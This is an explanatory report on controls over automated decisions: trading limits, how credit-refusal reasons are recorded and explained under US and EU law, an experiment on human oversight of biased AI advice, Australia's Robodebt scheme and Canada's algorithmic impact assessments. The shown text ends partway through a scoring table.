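The first three are contradiction checks, and the last is an authority check. The rule also generally requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer who trades through the broker's system can't raise their own credit limit. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

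Citigroup's London firm had trouble controlling who could change its limits. According to the PRA, between January 2020 and February 2021 traders changed the maximum value in a price-quoting system about 985 times without internal approval, which they did not know they needed. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit. A hard stop is in practice a soft stop if the person it is meant to block can change its threshold.

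### How often limits stop good orders

Enforcement cases mostly concern bad orders that got through, so they provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate. However, the PRA's notice describes two earlier incidents in which limits interfered with genuine trades at Citigroup.

In May 2018, a client moving shares from another bank needed Citigroup to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares of one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff split the purchase into two and resent the first part before the closing auction ended, but they did not notice until afterwards that the sale had been rejected. The unmatched purchase drove up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit worked as intended, but Citigroup's software should have split the orders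 before sending them.

In November 2020, a software update meant for clients' orders mistakenly applied price limits to Citigroup's own trades. The limits slowed the sale of shares against a $12.5 million basket and caused a minor loss.

The 2018 trade also shows why average daily volume is harder to use as a hard limit than total value. The client held 1.5 times as many of the company's shares as were traded on an average day, so a hard block at 95% of that volume would have stopped a genuine order. A $4 billion limit on total value would have allowed the entire client trade behind the 2022 mistake, which was about $1.1 billion.

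High limits reduce such interruptions but may catch very few errors. Mondaq's *SEC settles charges with firm for market access rule violations* describes a financial firm that set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". The firm's erroneous orders disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit triggers and to use that count when they review the limit. To calculate the false-alarm rate, a firm must also find out which of the stopped orders were correct.

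### Limits on AI-driven trading

Recent supervisory work treats limits of this kind as central to automated trading. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten UK trading firms and found that all had adequate checks before trading, but some had not defined or documented who was responsible for those checks. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances of progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review doesn't mention AI.

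ESMA's briefing followed an EU-wide review of pre-trade controls that ESMA (2024) launched after the May 2022 crash. The briefing is not binding and does not apply in the UK. It notes that some firms use generative AI and other machine learning to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human involvement. Firms should take the risks of those signals into account when they set their limits.

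The rules on algorithmic trading apply even when a person approves each trade, because ESMA considers an order algorithmic if an algorithm set its price, timing or quantity. Firms that trade this way must check every order they send to a trading venue, regardless of its size. ESMA expects value and volume limits to cover both the original order and the smaller orders made from it. It also expects a check on their running total, aimed at loops like the one at Knight.

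In ESMA's view, traders should also not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, or to get around it by splitting the order. Any change to the limit should first go through a thorough review that includes the firm's risk and compliance staff.

These limits would not catch an AI that sold the wrong company's shares in a normal amount at a normal price. ESMA addresses that risk through testing and explanation. Firms have to retest algorithms after material changes, and ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

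## Reasons for refusing credit

US law gives people who are refused credit a right to learn why, and EU law gives a similar right when software in effect made the decision. A lender can honour these rights only if it has kept a record of how it reached the refusal. Lenders used statistical scores long before modern AI, and the rules below mostly apply whether or not the score comes from AI.

### What the file has to contain

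Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan in March. The bank's software gives her 75 points, below the cut-off of 90, and recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer accepts the recommendation. When she complains in September, the bank needs six things to reconstruct the refusal.

| Record | In this case | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Her data as they stood in March | Card balances at 85% of her limits, two late payments | She has since paid off her cards, so a rerun gives a different score |
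| Model version | Version 4.2 | The bank may rerun a newer version that would have approved her |
| Score | 75 | The bank can't confirm that a rerun matches the original |
| Cut-off | 90 | If the cut-off is now 70, the refusal looks like a mistake |
| Reasons, and how the bank chose them | Two factors, with a comparison group | Nobody can check the refusal letter against the score |
| The person who adopted the result | The loan officer, and anything she considered besides the score | Nobody can tell whether a person reviewed the case |

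US rules require lenders to keep a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, along with the information they used to evaluate it and the reasons they gave. The rules don't specifically mention the model version.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

In this invented example, a bank's scorecard adds up points for four factors. To find the main reasons for refusing an applicant, the bank compares her points for each factor with those of other people and looks for the largest shortfalls. The reasons it finds depend on the comparison group, which could be people who only just qualified or everyone who applied.

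| Factor | Her points | Average of narrowly approved applicants | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 | 23 | 3 | 38 | 18 |
| Share of card limits used | 15 | 27 | 12 | 29 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 16 | 6 | 17 | 7 |
| Income | 30 | 26 | −4 | 31 | 1 |
| Total | 75 | 92 | 17 | 115 | 40 |

The applicant's two main problems are card use and a short credit history when she is compared with narrowly approved applicants, but late payments and card use when she is compared with all applicants. Her data, the model and the score are the same in both cases. Late payments rank lower in the first comparison because narrowly approved applicants tend to have them too.

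Both lists are accurate, and US regulators accept both methods. The official commentary on Regulation B, the main US rule on credit refusals, describes each comparison and allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. An auditor who doesn't know which baseline the bank used could wrongly conclude that the letter gave false reasons.

Neither list shows what would have changed the outcome. The scorecard gives at most 22 points for length of credit history, so even the longest history would have brought her score only to 87, three points short of approval. Using less than 30% of her card limits would have earned her 35 points for that factor instead of 15, bringing her total to 95, and she would have been approved.

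A scorecard makes it easy to calculate how much each factor lowered an applicant's score, because each factor has its own points. Many machine-learning models combine factors in ways that are harder to separate. Suppose a model deducts 20 points only when an applicant has both high card use and a short history. Changing either one would restore all 20 points, so each factor, tested alone, seems responsible for the entire loss. One common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, would assign 10 points to each. That is a reasonable convention, but another method could rank the reasons differently.

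### The US duty to give specific reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses a consumer's application, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the consumer that she can request them.

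A lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The reasons it gives must be factors that the system scored, and it can't omit a principal reason because that reason seems odd or embarrassing. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender uses both a score and an officer's judgment, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passed the score but the officer turned her down, the lender should give her the officer's reasons.

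A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" in the refusal letter without adding that the period was too short.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if the technology makes those reasons hard to identify. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason on the government's sample form when it was not the real one.

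The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and they remain on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau now reissues lawful guidance only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens.

The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies after the withdrawal. NCLC, a US consumer-law organisation, notes that the withdrawal notice contained no objection to the content or conclusions of any of the 67 documents. Lenders no longer have an official explanation of how the duty applies to complex models, but the law contains no exemption for a model its owner can't explain.

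### Guidance on bank models

Bank regulators separately publish guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or that a bank misuses. From 2011, the main document was *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, gives new guidance on how banks develop, test, monitor and govern models, including those they buy from vendors. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A credit score built by a machine-learning program from past loans would normally qualify, but a fixed rule such as "refuse anyone under 18" would not. The document also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on how examiners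 should assess credit-scoring models.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider these systems novel and rapidly evolving. The regulators planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. If a bank used a language model to assess loans, the new guidance wouldn't cover that model, but the bank would still have to give each refused applicant specific reasons.

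The guidance is also not binding. The OCC states that departing from it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. KPMG (2026) adds that regulators can still criticize poor risk management when it is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies it to every institution the FDIC supervises. The duty to give reasons applies to lenders of any size, including those that aren't banks.

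### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

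A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, token approval is not enough, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. The EDPS also warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

The *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) concerned a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused credit to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to reveal how much weight it gave each factor, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

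The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It reasoned that a different ruling would leave a gap in the law's protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

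The ruling did not ban credit scores. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

The Court also didn't set a percentage for "draws strongly". A lender that refuses everyone below the cut-off clearly meets the test. It is less certain whether a lender meets it if it also reads bank statements and approves a third of low-scoring applicants. A high rate of agreement with the score isn't enough to decide this, so the file needs to show what the officer examined besides the score.

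### What an explanation must contain

If Article 22 covers a decision, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had used an automated assessment and found her creditworthiness insufficient.

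The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

In the loan example, the bank could tell the applicant that she used 85% of her card limits and that using less than 30% would have raised her score from 75 to 95, enough for approval. That would be more useful to her than the full scorecard or a US-style letter that lists only "share of card limits used". The bank would still need to explain broadly how her other data affected the score, because one route to approval doesn't account for the whole result.

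Trade secrets don't automatically override an applicant's right to an explanation. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't settle the matter in advance by always favouring the company.

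### A reason given, a reason used and a good reason

A copy of the refusal letter proves that the bank gave a reason, but not that the model used it. Suppose a programming error makes the bank's software print "insufficient income" whenever card use is the main problem. The letters would still look complete, since each one gives a specific reason. Comparing the letter with the scorecard would expose the error, because the applicant in the example earned four more points for income than the average applicant who was narrowly approved.

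The bank can find out which reason the model used by rerunning version 4.2 on the March data, confirming that the score is 75, and then changing one factor at a time. This gives a precise answer for a scorecard. For a more complex model, the bank may have to rely on software that estimates each factor's influence, and the estimates can be wrong. A language model's written reasoning is even weaker evidence, because it may not match the process that produced the answer.

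A reason can be bad even if a rerun reproduces it perfectly. The model may have correctly used false information, for instance if a card company reported too low a limit, which made the applicant's card use look too high. A factor can also be a poor predictor of repayment, or unlawful to use. The bank needs to check the limit against the card company's records, the factor's predictive value against past loans, and the choice of factors against discrimination law.

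*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* gives an example from outside lending. The UK Home Office suspended a visa-screening algorithm after critics accused it of "entrenched racism" because it used nationality as a risk factor. Even after the factor was identified, people still disputed whether the government should have used it.

### An experiment with biased and fair advice

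Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a bad reason when the software displayed it openly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes their 2023 experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The study examined the assumption, also found in the EU AI Act, that human oversight can prevent discrimination.

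The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the hiring test, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending test, each stated how much they would repay from a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, with the option of repaying nothing. The researchers then trained machine-learning models on the results to predict who would perform or repay well.

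The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score. The biased models, which the paper calls "generic", also used gender and nationality. They favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the models. Bankers earned what their chosen applicant repaid, and the human-resources staff earned more if the person they hired completed more sums. Those with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, so they could see if the biased model marked a woman down for being a woman. The researchers also told the professionals that relying on that model might lead them to discriminate.

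Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Average repayment to bankers, per 100 points lent | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
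| Repayment if they had followed the AI | | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Average sums completed by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if they had followed the AI | | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Gender | Women favoured | No clear preference | Men favoured |
| Nationality | Some preference for Germans | Little change | Stronger preference for Germans |

The performance figures in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), suggest that the professionals would have earned more by following either AI. This advantage is probably overstated because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants that the professionals chose from and had no separate test set.

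Advice with so little influence could reverse the preference for women because that preference was small to begin with. Without AI, a woman paired with an otherwise similar man was chosen about 54% of the time. The bankers showed no significant preference by gender, nationality or age when deciding without AI, so the gender result is weaker evidence about lending than about hiring.

### Conflicting accounts of the results

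The Joint Research Centre's own summaries give different impressions. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was designed to be fair. A reader of the second summary could easily assume that overseers followed the AI most of the time.

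The paper's results reconcile the two, because the professionals gave both AIs little weight, and about equally little. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take advice from software algorithm aversion, and contrast it with automation bias. The doctors who accepted planted errors from a language model had the opposite problem. The professionals in Gaudeul's study often disagreed with the AI, but chose no better than people who had no AI.

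Professionals who said they preferred Italians or women chose them more often, but this was equally true without AI. The researchers found no sign that even a fair AI helped people discriminate more precisely, which had been one of their concerns.

The accounts also differ on gender. One passage in the full report describes both AIs as reducing gender discrimination, because men, who had been at a disadvantage, did better with either. The paper explains more clearly that the disadvantage for men disappeared with the fair AI and became a disadvantage for women with the biased one. Gaudeul and colleagues add that the biased model's grades for gender had only a marginal effect on individual choices, while its grades for nationality had a clearer effect.

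The paper concludes that professionals followed the biased AI more often when it matched their own preferences. The evidence for nationality is less consistent. The full report finds in one place that the AI's preference for Germans had a larger effect on Italian professionals, and in another that it had a larger effect on German professionals.

### What the experiment means for lenders

The experiment differed from bank lending in ways that could matter. A loan was worth €4.30, the borrower could legally keep everything, and the professionals compared two strangers instead of approving or refusing one. Nobody asked them to justify a choice to an applicant or a manager. Having to write down reasons might have made them more careful, or just better at finding acceptable reasons for choices they had already made.

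Disclosure alone seems a weak safeguard. The professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. How much they said they relied on the AI was also not significantly related to how often they followed it. A bank that surveys its loan officers about their use of a score may therefore learn little about how they actually use it.

In interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the outcomes of the combined human and AI process for bias and let reviewers record why they overrode a recommendation.

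Monitoring outcomes would catch a problem that reviewing individual files can miss. The preference for Germans under the biased AI emerged from more than 5,700 choices, and in almost any one of them a professional could have cited the chosen applicant's income, education or interview score as a plausible reason.

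## Australia's Robodebt scheme

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits and to demand the money back. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used rule-based automation, not AI, and its arithmetic was simple enough to check with a calculator. No law allowed the government to establish a debt in this way, and government lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began.

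### How the software calculated a debt

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight because their entitlement depended on that fortnight's earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, describes how DHS tested those reports. The software took a person's employment income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to show that their report was correct, and demanded repayment if they did not.

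Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on a benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her tax records show A$26,000 for the year, so the software assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Reported earnings | No report needed | A$0 |
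| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting | None | A$1,000 |

She appears to have hidden A$13,000. The calculated debt would be smaller, because benefits fall gradually as earnings rise. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a rule invented for this example), the software would calculate an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, even though she owes nothing.

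Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method, explains in Austaxpolicy that many people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are particularly affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The method could also miss real overpayments. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on benefit but reports only A$1,000 a fortnight, then has no pay or benefit for the rest of the year. His fortnightly average over the year is also A$1,000, so the software finds no discrepancy.

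### What a contradiction check would have compared

The software compared each report with an estimate it had just made rather than with a recorded fact. A gap between the report and the estimate was a reason to ask questions but didn't establish a debt.

A proper contradiction check would have compared the fortnightly reports with payslips and employment dates. In the woman's case, the dates show that she left her job before the benefit began. Her payslips add up to the A$26,000 in the tax records, and none covers a fortnight on benefit, so her reports and the tax records agree. Employment dates alone would not be enough for a casual worker whose shifts varied within one job, so DHS would have needed payslips for each fortnight.

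Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work. DHS looked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people would have needed payslips more than five years old. Someone who had thrown them away, and whose former employer had closed, could end up with a debt even if every report was accurate. As with the missing price data at Citigroup, the safer rule would have been to stop until someone supplied the missing information.

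### The 2014 advice and the Cabinet proposal

DHS first raised the idea in late 2014 with the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the findings of a Royal Commission (a public inquiry) on the advice that followed. DSS's in-house lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required the department to consider a person's actual income in each fortnight. Separate policy advice concluded that averaging did not comply with the legislation and that the resulting debts might be wrong.

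A former DSS director told the Royal Commission that the legal advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen", according to SBS News. A DSS lawyer told the same hearing that the department had not shared the advice with DHS. DHS still knew the conclusion, because its briefing to ministers in February 2015 included DSS's view that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

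The proposal drafted for Cabinet by 3 March omitted the warning. It did not mention averaging or any legal risk, and it stated that no legislation was required. It also said the new approach would "not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", which the Royal Commission found to be false. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct, but that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the proposal was being prepared.

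The government had therefore checked its authority and received the right answer, but the ministers who approved the scheme did not see that answer in the proposal. A record linking the proposal to the legal advice would have exposed the contradiction.

### Later warnings and the end of averaging

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly calling the scheme inaccurate and possibly unlawful. DHS paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry.

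The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. According to the Royal Commission, she did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting in January. When DSS later handed over the advice, it wrongly said that the advice concerned a different version of the scheme. In April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and DHS resumed it.

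Recipients had more success at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The Federal Court of Australia refers to "numerous" tribunal decisions that rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but DHS kept using averaging to demand money from other recipients. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security.

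In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

On 27 November 2019, the Federal Court made orders in a case that Deanna Amato, a recipient, had brought to challenge her debt. The government consented, without a contested trial, to a declaration that the demand was invalid because the averaged income could not establish that she owed the money. In 2020, the government decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* notes. This was more than five years after DSS first received its lawyers' advice.

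### Why an official's sign-off could not help

Nobody in the government had the power to do what Robodebt did, so officials could not have solved the problem by asking someone more senior, the way a bank officer can pass on a large loan application that they lack the mandate to approve.

An Act of Parliament gives the government its power to recover benefit overpayments. Under that Act, a person's entitlement depends on their income in the relevant fortnight, and they owe a debt only if they received more than they were entitled to. A department can delegate to an official only the powers it has. Cabinet can approve a policy and the money to run it, but only Parliament can change the Act.

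Debt notices based only on income averaging would still have been unlawful even if an official had signed each one. Setting the approver's seniority in advance, as Canada's rules for automated government decisions do, would not have changed this. An official could have made a difference by obtaining the payslips, because any debt would then have been based on actual earnings.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Staff who looked at each file might have noticed that someone had changed jobs or studied for half the year. This would have improved the check for contradictions, but it would not have given the scheme legal authority.

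Australian law also governs whether a computer may make the decision at all. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials preparing new laws that a system making an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. Such authority would not make every calculation lawful, because Parliament could allow a computer to decide whether someone owes money and still require it to use that person's actual fortnightly income.

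### Whether a computer-generated letter is a decision

Even when an official has the necessary power, it may be unclear whether anyone has used it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned Joseph Pintarich, who owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million. About A$335,000 of this was interest, which his accountant asked the office to cancel.

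An officer discussed the request with both men and then entered some details into a computer template. The software produced a letter stating that the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this amount included estimated interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

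All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but two of them held that the tax office had made no decision to cancel the interest. In their view, such a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He believed he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than A$75,000, when in fact he had the legal authority to cancel all the interest.

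Justice Kerr disagreed, arguing that an agency should not be able to disown a letter from an authorised officer just because the officer had meant something else. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal work, and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He also warned that the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" as agencies automate their work.

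The majority thought such cases would be rare, but Kerr doubted this. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). Huggins (2018) argues in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that the case raises questions about whether traditional legal doctrines still suit the digital age.

A computer has no mental process of the kind the majority required. If a court applied the same test to a fully automated refusal, the applicant might have no decision to challenge. An agency might also withdraw a favourable result that someone had already relied on. The case doesn't settle either point, because it concerned a specific power in tax law and a letter that didn't match an officer's intentions. Parliament can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr gives the 2011 law on registering business names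 as an example.

### Debts, refunds and compensation

The Federal Court of Australia gives these figures for the scheme and the two class-action settlements that followed.

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully asserted | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money recovered | About A$751 million | About 381,000 |
| Settlement approved in 2021 | About A$112 million | |
| Additional settlement approved in June 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million | |

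The average demand was about A$4,100, and those who paid lost about A$2,000 each. DHS took some of the money directly from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The asserted debts and the two settlements add up to about that amount, but the government never collected roughly A$1 billion of those debts. The A$751 million in refunds and the two settlements add up to about A$1.4 billion.

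A debt could be unlawful even if the person owed money. The 2026 settlement includes a category for people whose debts, when recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered from them. The court's figures do not show how many of the 433,000 were in this position, so they measure how many people received unlawful demands, but not how often the software was wrong about whether someone had been overpaid.

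The second settlement was possible because the Royal Commission had uncovered documents that were unavailable to the claimants in 2021. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Of the A$548.5 million, up to A$475 million is for compensation and the funder's commission, and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

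People who repaid an unlawful debt can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them harm. Both groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, which may lead to a larger payment. The judge noted many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt, and the settlement also covers people close to those who died who developed a psychiatric illness as a result. On current estimates, the last individual payments will arrive by the end of July 2028.

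### Automated benefit cancellations after Robodebt

A second welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, also cancelled benefits unlawfully. According to InnovationAus, job seekers receive demerit points if they don't attend appointments or apply for jobs, and enough points can lead to suspended, reduced or cancelled payments.

In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the system had unlawfully cancelled at least 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. According to Information Age, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations failed to update a core computer system after the law changed. The Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025) adds that errors cancelled another 45 people's payments even after a pause. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* links those 45 to a different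 section of the law, under which cancellations continued until 24 September 2024.

Robodebt lacked legal authority from the start, whereas in this case the law changed while the software kept running. An authority check at launch would not have caught that change, so an agency needs to record which section of the law each automated rule depends on and test the rule again when Parliament amends that section.

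IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had also failed to create a Digital Protections Framework that Parliament required in 2022. The department promised not to resume automated cancellations until its systems complied with the law. The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, and the department accepted the recommendations that apply to it (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025).

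### Reform by late 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations specifically on automated decisions. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. The commission said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The second was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions for technical problems, fairness, bias and ease of use.

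Other recommendations addressed the missing legal advice. Each new proposal to Cabinet should state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they decided not to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

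Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but the two on automation were only to "consider" reform. It held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, it announced that the Attorney-General would lead the development of a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

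On 7 September 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill on automated decision-making. Its main requirements are transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight of high-risk decisions with the power to override them, and a fast right to review, according to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework, according to a September report on Chaney's website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026).

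Chaney's main example is a tool that sets the level of home care support for older people. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports her complaint that for most of a year, staff could not override a result they believed was wrong. The government agreed to a remedy after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate. Chaney says the remedy covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

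From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will have to include key details about automated decision-making, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). This narrower change would not give an aged-care assessor the power to correct a wrong result.

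## Canada's rules for automated government decisions

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system, it completes a questionnaire that scores the system's risk. The score determines whether the software may decide alone, what explanation people receive and how senior the official approving the launch must be.

Canada's rules for automated government decisions are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration, introduced in 2019. It requires departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Directive isn't limited to AI, and it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it can cover software that only summarises an applicant's file for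 an officer.

### From answers to an impact level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to mitigate them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum score for each area.

Suppose the immigration department wants a machine-learning model to sort visitor visa applications. The model would confirm that applicants in routine cases are eligible and send all other applications to officers. The scores in the last column are invented.

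| Area | Questions | Maximum | Visa example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 20 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
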